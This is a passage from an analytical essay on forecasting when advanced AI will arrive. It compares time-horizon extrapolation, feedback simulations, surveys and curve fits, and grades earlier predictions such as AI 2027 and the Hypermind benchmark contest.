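tokens. If the gap is 0.01 (in natural-logarithm units) and the judge wants odds of 100 to one, *N* is about 460 tokens, or a few paragraphs. If the gap is a tenth of that, the judge needs 4,600. The forecaster picks a length that would imply real competence, such as that of a scientific paper, and solves for *C*. The reasoning is that a model whose papers even a perfect judge could not tell from scientists' papers could presumably do whatever goes into writing them. Human judges are far from perfect,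 so the true requirement may be lower.

This gives much slower progress than the time horizon does. In a fit that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the gap shrinks roughly as compute to the power −0.15, so halving it takes about 100 times as much compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner's basic rates imply, the length over which a model can pass for human doubles every two years.

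The most doubtful assumption is that imitating text is the right target. A model can be worse than people at imitating a mathematician's prose and better at proving theorems, and RL trains models to produce results that score well rather than text that sounds human. The method is probably best read as a rough upper limit on the compute that pretraining alone would need, and it doesn't help much in predicting when a particular skill will arrive.

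### Simulating the feedback

None of these methods accounts for AI speeding up its own development. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, built a simulation that does. Its inputs include projected compute, the number of human researchers and METR's time horizons. The simulation first estimates when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the forecasters set this milestone by choosing a time horizon they think would suffice and working out how much effective compute is needed to reach it.

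The simulation then moves to "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Faster coding lets a company run and analyse more experiments, better models choose better experiments, and both help improve the next model. The program repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to produce a spread of dates. The simulation's weakest point is that the data fix only some of those quantities. The forecasters guess the rest, including how long a task an AI must manage before it can replace a programming staff.

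The group's dates have moved a good deal within a year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The August update brought the dates only slightly closer, but the November update brought them much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the contributors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. The contributors also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before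 2029.

Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying the company, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. On an internal Anthropic index similar in purpose to the ECI, yearly progress rose from about 15 points to about 29 around October 2025. METR's central estimate of the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7).

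Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their simulation had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. They therefore kept only the runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median date moved later, because the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most of the runs they had kept.

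Discarding runs is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but here it leaves only a few runs that the forecasters had thought unlikely. If METR's estimate is too high, these are the wrong runs to keep. The model may also be wrong in a way that choosing among its runs can't fix. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled why the model failed.

They checked the result with simpler methods. A straight-line projection of research taste at the recent pace gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extending the trend in researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. These dates are close together, but most rest on recent figures from the same company, so they don't independently confirm the result. METR adds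 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate properly.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts that the evidence points to earlier dates but puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. That seems the more careful reading of one partly redacted report. It is also still a very short forecast by the standards of the field.

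### Reasoning from what AI still cannot do

Ege Erdil, a researcher who worked at Epoch AI, has argued for timelines of decades by starting from the abilities that machines lack. This approach draws heavily on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that perception and movement, though easy for people, are much harder to automate than chess or calculation, which people find difficult. A forecaster lists the abilities a machine would need to fully replace a worker, judges how hard each missing ability is, and asks how quickly researchers have automated comparable abilities before.

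The advantage of this method is that a rising benchmark score does not count as progress on an ability the benchmark leaves out. METR's November finding that models still fail at judgement tasks fits this method quite well. But the method has no reliable way to measure difficulty. Before a problem is solved, researchers often have little idea whether it needs a new invention or just more training, and they may add another missing ability to the list each time AI gains an old one. A forecaster using this method should say in advance which tasks, if AI completed them, would lead to an earlier forecast date.

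### Asking many people

Surveys and forecasting platforms let respondents choose their own method. The organisers write a question, collect dates or probabilities and usually report the median. Respondents can consider things that no formula includes, such as regulation or war. But few of them may have thought hard about the question, and those who have may all be looking at the same charts.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods for the research organisation RAND. Language models did most of the drafting, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The largest survey it discusses, by Grace and colleagues, questioned AI researchers in 2023. Their median answer for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Their median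 for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although many readers would treat the two outcomes as one.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more recent panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, were much earlier in July 2026. They were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which must also pass a robotics test (about 1,900 forecasters). Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts for such thresholds had dropped from about fifty years away to about five by 2025.

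### Writing scenarios instead of dates

Some organisations describe several scenarios instead of choosing a single path. They take the current evidence, vary the main uncertainties and describe what each outcome would look like. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, sorts the possibilities up to 2030 into four classes, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, likewise treats a plateau, steady growth and a dramatic acceleration as plausible by 2030.

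This helps with planning because a ministry can check whether its policies would work in each case without first deciding which case is most likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts in much this way, along with signs that should prompt a rethink. Examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating over half of AI research. METR's latest horizon is not far from the first sign, at least on benchmark tasks.

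But four classes that range from a stall to an acceleration cover nearly everything that could happen, so without probabilities, no outcome could show the set to be wrong. Readers also can't tell whether the accelerating case should get a tenth of the planning budget or half of it.

### Why careful forecasters differ by decades

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The Automated Coder has to replace programmers at one kind of company. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI falls short of that standard is enough to delay the date. Both forecasts could be right even if their dates are many years apart.

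Conditions attached to a question also change the answer. The institute's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. That puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, so the median would be later without the condition. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody substantially slows development, so a person who thinks a deliberate slowdown is fairly likely could accept all of its modelling and still expect a later date. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of a question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

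A small disagreement about how much progress AGI requires can also become a large disagreement about when it will arrive. Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year for four more years, and then, as money and chips run short, tenfold every five years. A forecaster who thinks AGI takes 10,000 times more effective compute than today's models expects it in four years. One who thinks it takes a million times more expects it in fourteen. If growth never slowed, they would be only two years apart. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project says that its own forecasts are more uncertain for later dates, partly because compute and research staff grow more slowly the further ahead one looks.

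Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still often reach very different conclusions after agreeing on definitions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give a measured trend against obstacles that nobody has measured. A forecaster who has seen deep learning pass several supposed limits will tend to expect the trend to continue, while one who has seen good benchmark results fail to carry over into ordinary work will expect that to happen again.

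## How much do the data say about the shape of the curve?

A forecaster who trusts a measured trend still has to choose a curve to extend. METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but curves that speed up or level off can pass near most of the same points.

### Three curves that start alike

An exponential curve, $h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/T}$, doubles at fixed intervals of *T*.

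On a faster-than-exponential curve, the doublings get shorter. In one simple version, each takes a fraction *r* of the time the last one took, so *n* doublings take

$t = T\,\dfrac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$.

However large *n* gets, *t* never reaches *T*/(1 − *r*), so the curve goes to infinity at that date. No real quantity can do this, so the formula has to fail before then.

A logistic curve, or sigmoid, rises towards a ceiling *L*:

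$h(t) = \dfrac{L}{1 + 2^{-(t - t_m)/T}}$.

At the midpoint $t_m$, also called the inflection point, the horizon is half the ceiling and stops gaining speed. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula becomes

$h(t) \approx L \times 2^{-t_m/T} \times 2^{t/T}$,

which is an exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves this expression unchanged. Early data therefore can't distinguish a low ceiling that is near from a high one that is far away. Three doublings before the midpoint, the logistic curve is only 11% below the exponential.

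Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon and *T* is four months. The logistic curve in the table reaches its midpoint after two years, and on the faster-than-exponential curve each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Curve | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7.2 hours | 33 hours | 58 hours |
| Exponential | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
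| Faster than exponential | 10.4 hours | 415 hours | 3.8 million hours |

After one year, the highest of the three curves is less than one and a half times the lowest. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the upper bound was more than four times the lower. A forecaster could not tell the curves apart after a year from one measurement that noisy, and would need measurements of several more models to be confident.

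### A levelling-off fitted to METR's data

In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues considered a logistic curve and put its inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 models that had each set a record, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

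On the tasks then in use, METR measured 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues found that the logistic curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured errors in minutes, which gives the few longest horizons most of the weight, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. A logistic curve with this midpoint and ceiling that also passes near the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) would give GPT-4 well under a minute, whereas METR had measured about five. That error is only a few minutes, but it is more than a factor of five, which is large for a curve meant to describe growth since 2019.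 Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and that they tested their curves on the same data they had fitted them to.

Newer models soon passed the 200-minute ceiling. By January, METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks, although the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed in February with about 12 hours, after METR had changed its tasks in a way that raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives a little over five hours, which is about the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval and less than half the central estimate. The horizon reported in November was around 40 hours, so the fitted curve failed as a forecast within the year.

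Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a horizon is the product of the base model's ability and a boost from training it to reason, each following its own logistic curve. They estimated that the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would pass its own in June 2026. On this view, reasoning kept total growth looking exponential as gains from the base model slowed, and progress will flatten without another advance on that scale.

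The two-part model gave nearly the same projection as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so only later results can distinguish between them. The early evidence is against a plateau. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about nine and a half hours in November 2026. The reported figure is four times that, though it comes from a newer set of tasks. A forecaster can still explain the excess by adding a third advance to the model, with its own logistic curve. Because the model can be extended this way, the general idea is very hard to refute, but forecasters can't use it to predict when growth will slow unless they can predict when the advances will stop. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology, and say that continued exponential growth is also plausible.

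### The case for growth faster than exponential

The argument for acceleration starts from how the chance of failure grows with the length of a task. If a model has a probability ε of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − ε)^*n*, which falls to one half at about 0.69/ε steps. With a 1% error rate, the model completes about 69 steps half the time, and with a 0.5% rate, about 138. Halving the error rate at regular intervals therefore makes the horizon grow exponentially.

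But a model that learns to notice and repair its own mistakes could bring its rate of fatal mistakes close to zero, and its horizon would then grow without any matching increase in difficulty. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a common form of this view, that an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks should also be able to do tasks of several months.

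A reader of Todd's post replied that this isn't how people work. A junior developer may learn to deliver a major feature over several weeks with little supervision, but still not be as good as a senior developer at planning and guiding a project with a million lines of code. If longer tasks need new skills as well as more steps, each doubling may be as hard as the last, or harder. The reply removes the reason to think acceleration is automatic, but growth could still be faster than exponential, since a model might also learn the senior skills quickly.

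Readers can already check one faster-than-exponential forecast. A commenter in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), an online discussion thread, read the accelerating line in the *AI 2027* scenario as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes that December, about a ninth of the predicted level. But Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours the following spring, so the forecast was only some months early. On a curve this steep, a small error in timing produces a large error in the predicted level, so a single miss can't rule out faster-than-exponential growth.

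Todd judged Mythos to be ahead of the trend on agentic coding and expected its 80% horizon to be about six hours, which would mean six months of progress in two months. Even if that had proved right, Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was a more likely explanation than a new, faster trend.

### Epoch's test for a break in the trend

Epoch AI tried to settle the question by testing which curves predict best. For each of its four measures, it fitted eight candidate curves to the early data, checked their predictions against later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main test was how well a curve predicted the next six months. This is a much better test than how closely a curve fits known points, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

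A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. None of the eight candidates Epoch tested levels off at a ceiling, although the ones made of separate straight lines could have shown a slowdown. The test is therefore good evidence of a speed-up since 2024 but very little evidence for or against a plateau in 2029.

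All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Companies have deliberately worked on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning. The two fields also have some of the few benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models to show a trend. The speed-up may therefore partly reflect which subjects researchers can measure over several years.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, but its growth rate over the past three years is fairly similar to that of METR's time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the benchmark's results into human working time and finds that one exponential fits from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8). METR's horizons, which did speed up, have doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023.

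A jump and a steeper slope are easy to confuse when there are only a few models, but they lead to very different forecasts, because a jump raises every later value by the same factor while the effect of a steeper slope compounds. This difficulty also affects METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has almost doubled in speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the earlier growth might have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in slope. Unreleased models make a steeper slope more likely, but outsiders can't examine them.

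Whether progress counts as exponential also depends on the scale. Since 2024, the ECI has risen roughly linearly while time horizons have grown exponentially, even though both describe much the same models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether capability itself is growing exponentially without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. No AI measure has this property. The objection is sound for statements about "capability" in general, but it doesn't apply to a forecast that the 50% horizon will reach a working year by a given date, because that forecast is only about the measure.

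### How the starting date changes the rate

A forecaster who settles on an exponential still has to decide which models to include. In January 2026, METR calculated the doubling time for three starting dates.

| First models included | Doubling time | Growth over three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 48-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 330-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 5,000-fold |

The longest record has the most data, but it mixes models that could barely write a paragraph with agents that use tools. A record that starts in 2024 better reflects how developers build models today, but it contains so few models that one unusual release can change the slope. The slope also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which gives 100-fold growth over three years instead of the 330-fold growth on the newer set. METR found that the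 new tasks had lowered the horizons of the oldest models in the comparison and raised those of recent ones, and both changes make the line steeper.

Fits to very short records can give absurd results. In the personal blog *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell to 123 days once Opus 4.6 was included. The blog's own fit to the latest six months gave 45.5 days, which would mean more than 17-million-fold growth in three years. By November, the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The extreme rate seems to have come from a few noisy measurements.

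The estimated growth rate is uncertain even with a fixed starting date. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, so three years of growth could multiply the horizon by anything from about 110 to 1,200. Starting from the 5.3 hours that METR gave Opus 4.5, the horizon would reach somewhere between 15 working weeks and a little over three working years. METR calculated the interval by resampling its tasks and the models' attempts at them, so it reflects uncertainty about the past rate. A forecaster also has to allow for the possibility that the rate will change.

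### How errors grow with distance

Other technologies give some idea of how much to add. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond collected the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They made forecasts from each possible year in the records, using only the previous few years of data, and compared them with what happened. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts, looking up to twenty years ahead.

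They treated progress as a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, then

$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$,

where μ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. In METR's method, which fits a line through all the points, an unusually good year is a temporary departure and the forecast returns to the line. In a random walk, the next year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

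For a forecast τ years ahead based on *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error, in units of the squared size of a typical shock, is

$\dfrac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \dfrac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$.

The τ term inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which partly cancel one another. The τ²/*m* term comes from error in the estimate of the slope, μ. A forecaster with few years of data will get the slope slightly wrong, and the effect of that error grows with every year of the forecast.

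METR's original record covered about six years. With *m* = 6, the expression in brackets is 1.17 for a one-year forecast and 9.17 for a five-year one. The square root of their ratio is 2.8, so the typical error is 2.8 times as large at five years as at one. Because these are errors in a logarithm, the factor by which the forecast misses is raised to the power 2.8. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was already too low by a factor of 1.7 in November. If that were a typical one-year error, a typical five-year forecast would be off by a factor of about 4.4 in either direction.

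That is tolerable when the forecast growth is a few hundredfold. But a forecaster who trusts only the data since 2024 has fewer than three yearly changes, and the formula requires more than three. Quarterly figures would help estimate the size of the shocks, but they wouldn't make the slope much more certain, because that depends on the length of the record.

Several things could make AI harder to forecast than this. Farmer and Lafond found that good years tend to follow good years, which makes errors in long forecasts larger than the simple formula implies. They also found that the fastest-improving technologies had the largest shocks, and METR's horizons have grown faster than the cost of any of the 53 technologies fell. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies with no clear record of improvement, including nuclear power, so their study is less informative about trends that fail. But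 some of the 53 trends did change, and they concluded that these changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

### Gaps in the public record

Their method needs a long series of comparable measurements. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked whether such a series exists for AI, using public evidence on 62 selected systems up to 12 August 2026.

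Costa first looked for systems with both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon, and found only seven. Companies that keep their models private often don't disclose the compute, and Costa had no estimate for any private model released in 2026. The 35 systems whose parameters anyone can download all had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. A forecaster therefore has only seven points for plotting horizon against compute to see whether returns are shrinking.

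Changes to the benchmarks also make the shape of the curve harder to judge. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both its old and new tasks, and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A chart that joins the two scales without correction can therefore bend where the tasks change, even if progress is steady. Costa estimated that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the scales would take about 31 systems measured on both. METR changed its tasks again in November, so the newest horizons need a new comparison.

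The evidence also comes from very few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's January 2026 version of the time horizon. These results share tasks, software and statistical choices, so a mistake in any of them could affect all 52. The proportion depends on what Costa chose to collect, and AI companies have much more data than they publish. But a forecaster outside those companies who counts each new METR horizon as independent confirmation of the trend will be overconfident.

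## How have earlier multi-year forecasts turned out?

Farmer and Lafond could test their method on more than 6,000 forecasts because cost records for many technologies go back decades, but AI has nothing comparable. One of the larger sets of AI forecasts covers 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Most other forecasts that people cite come from contests, blog posts and interviews, and some are much easier to grade than others.

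### Forecasts of scores and other numbers

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level.

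When the best model solved 6.9% of the MATH benchmark, contestants in a forecasting competition predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) notes in *AI forecasting one year in* that the result came out on the day the first forecasts fell due, so the contestants would have looked much better if it had come out a day later.

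Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range contestants could enter, but that explains only part of the miss. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit, and it gave roughly a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%. But progress was somewhat slower than expected on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

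After Minerva, some forecasters did much better. Steinhardt's predictions for June 2023 were slightly too high on MATH, where accuracy reached 69.6%, and slightly too low on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranks the Metaculus crowd about level with himself and ahead of both the AI experts and the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' initial forecasts, which did not account for Minerva, gave only a 5% chance that accuracy on MATH would pass 55% by 2024. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

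Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a later group of 421 people who predicted, around the start of 2025, where AI would stand at the end of that year. Their median forecast was almost exact on two of five benchmarks, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other two, including by 20 points on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. Respondents who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so being right about benchmarks is weak evidence that a forecaster is right about full automation.

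The same people expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure. But even if they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, a threefold rise, which was at the high end of what many assumed, would have given only about $19 billion.

Forecasts based on METR's time horizon have also been too low so far, at least on benchmark tasks. In March 2025 METR projected that if the trend of the previous six years continued, AI would carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade. On that trend, the 50% horizon would now be about seven hours. The reported figure is about 40 hours, although METR has changed its tasks since then. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it would take about two more doublings. That would happen by mid-2027 at the recent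 pace, or by early 2028 at the old one.

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, forecast that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Claude Mythos Preview passed that mark at a 50% success rate but reached only about four hours at 80%. Schrittwieser didn't specify a success rate, so a reader can fairly judge the forecast right or wrong.

| Forecast | Made | For | Outcome |
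|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7% on MATH (Hypermind) | 2021 | June 2022 | 50.3% |
| 57.1% on MMLU (Hypermind) | 2021 | June 2022 | About 68% |
| Over 50% on MATH (Hypermind) | 2021 | June 2025 | Reached in June 2022 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Metaculus median) | 2023 | 2028 | Gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
| 40% on FrontierMath (survey) | Around the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | 40.7% |
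| $16 billion in AI company revenue (survey) | Around the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Month-long tasks (METR) | March 2025 | End of decade | Open, ahead of schedule on benchmarks |
| Eight-hour tasks (Schrittwieser) | September 2025 | Mid-2026 | Met at 50% success, missed at 80% |

### Forecasts of what AI would be like and how people would use it

Steinhardt concluded from Minerva that people tend to underestimate change in a fast-moving field because they start from today's best model and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. *What will GPT 2030 look like* (Steinhardt, 2023) instead extends past rates of progress. It predicts that a leading language model of 2030 will be superhuman at coding and hacking, better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems, and able to work for several human-equivalent days before needing correction. In machine-learning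 research, the model would run experiments and write up the results, while people chose the direction and judged the work.

So far these predictions look cautious, if anything. A 40-hour horizon is already several working days, though only at 50% success on fairly tidy tasks. The division of labour he described is also close to today's. OpenAI's agents complete a good share of research tasks that take a few hours, but models still do badly at judgement tasks. They failed to design useful evaluations for METR and, according to Newsroom America, were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

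Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a similar record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges nearly all of it right. American limits on chip exports to China and an AI victory at the negotiation game Diplomacy both came in 2022, two or three years earlier than the scenario predicted. The rise in AI propaganda it predicted did not happen. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027* wrote this assessment, and a stricter reader might rate the scenario lower.

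Other forecasts are hard to grade because their wording is vague. Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals in about 71% of comparisons on GDPval, its own test of work from 44 occupations. That result arguably satisfies both predictions if they refer to self-contained assignments like those in the test, but not if they refer to ordinary employment.

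Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 has another year to run. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do an AI researcher's job but gave no probability, so if they can't by the end of that year, he can still say that it was plausible.

Forecasts that AI would take over whole jobs have a worse record. In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor lists more recent misses, including a claim that one agent, Manus, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Taylor also grades as false Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year after that prediction, Anthropic reported that AI was writing about 80% of the company's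 code, according to 80,000 Hours.

| Forecast | Made | For | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than radiologists (Hinton) | 2016 | About 2021 | Hospitals still rely on radiologists |
| A million Tesla robotaxis (Elon Musk) | 2019 | 2020 | Missed; a small service began in 2025 |
| AI runs machine-learning experiments, people direct (Steinhardt) | 2023 | 2030 | Open, already partly true |
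| Models do an AI researcher's job (Aschenbrenner) | 2024 | 2027 | Open |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
| Models match experts in many industries (Schrittwieser) | September 2025 | End of 2026 | Claimed on a test, unproven at work |

Numerical forecasts did best when they covered about a year and started from a recent rate of progress. Descriptions of what the systems would be able to do have held up over longer periods, but partly because a friendly grader has more room to count a description as correct. Forecasts about society did worst, with some too high and others too low. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The same respondents expected only half the actual revenue, even though they were unusually bullish about AI.

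### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company month by month towards superintelligence. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario.

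AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but 7 of the 15 concern computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category to get the 65% figure.

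In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90% and used about 75% for its projections. The forecasters had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the inaccurate one for SWE-bench, so some of the apparent improvement may come from that change.

The newest evidence is mixed. The scenario predicted that AI would speed up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and the August grading found that progress was further behind on this than on anything else it scored for pace. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's study of Anthropic, which would put progress much closer to the prediction. But a version of their earlier timelines model that matches the scenario's pace predicts an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The latest 50% horizon is about one week, and the 80% horizon must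 be shorter.

The forecasters judged most of their descriptions of 2025 to be on pace. As predicted, companies launched personal-assistant agents that few people used, and coding agents spread among programmers. The account of early 2026, which centred on automated coding, also held up. For mid-2026, the forecasters predicted that China would merge its AI projects and that the leading company would secure itself against major criminal groups, but neither happened. The forecasters concede that one passage, about how developers train models, was already true when they published it.

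At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold like the beginning. Most of the scenario's dramatic change comes in 2027, when AI takes over AI research. A forecaster who doubted that part could have predicted much the same 2025, so the grades so far are little evidence for either view.

One wrong growth rate can throw off a multi-year forecast even when its other rates are about right. In the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a reader quotes a review of Cotra's 2020 report. According to the review, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was 200%. Compounded over five years, the improvements at those two rates differ by a factor of about 65.

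### The wall of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and long-standing advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many commentators concluded that overall AI progress was about to stall.

In December OpenAI announced o3. According to the survey organisers' figures, it raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. Epoch's index also rose faster after reasoning models arrived.

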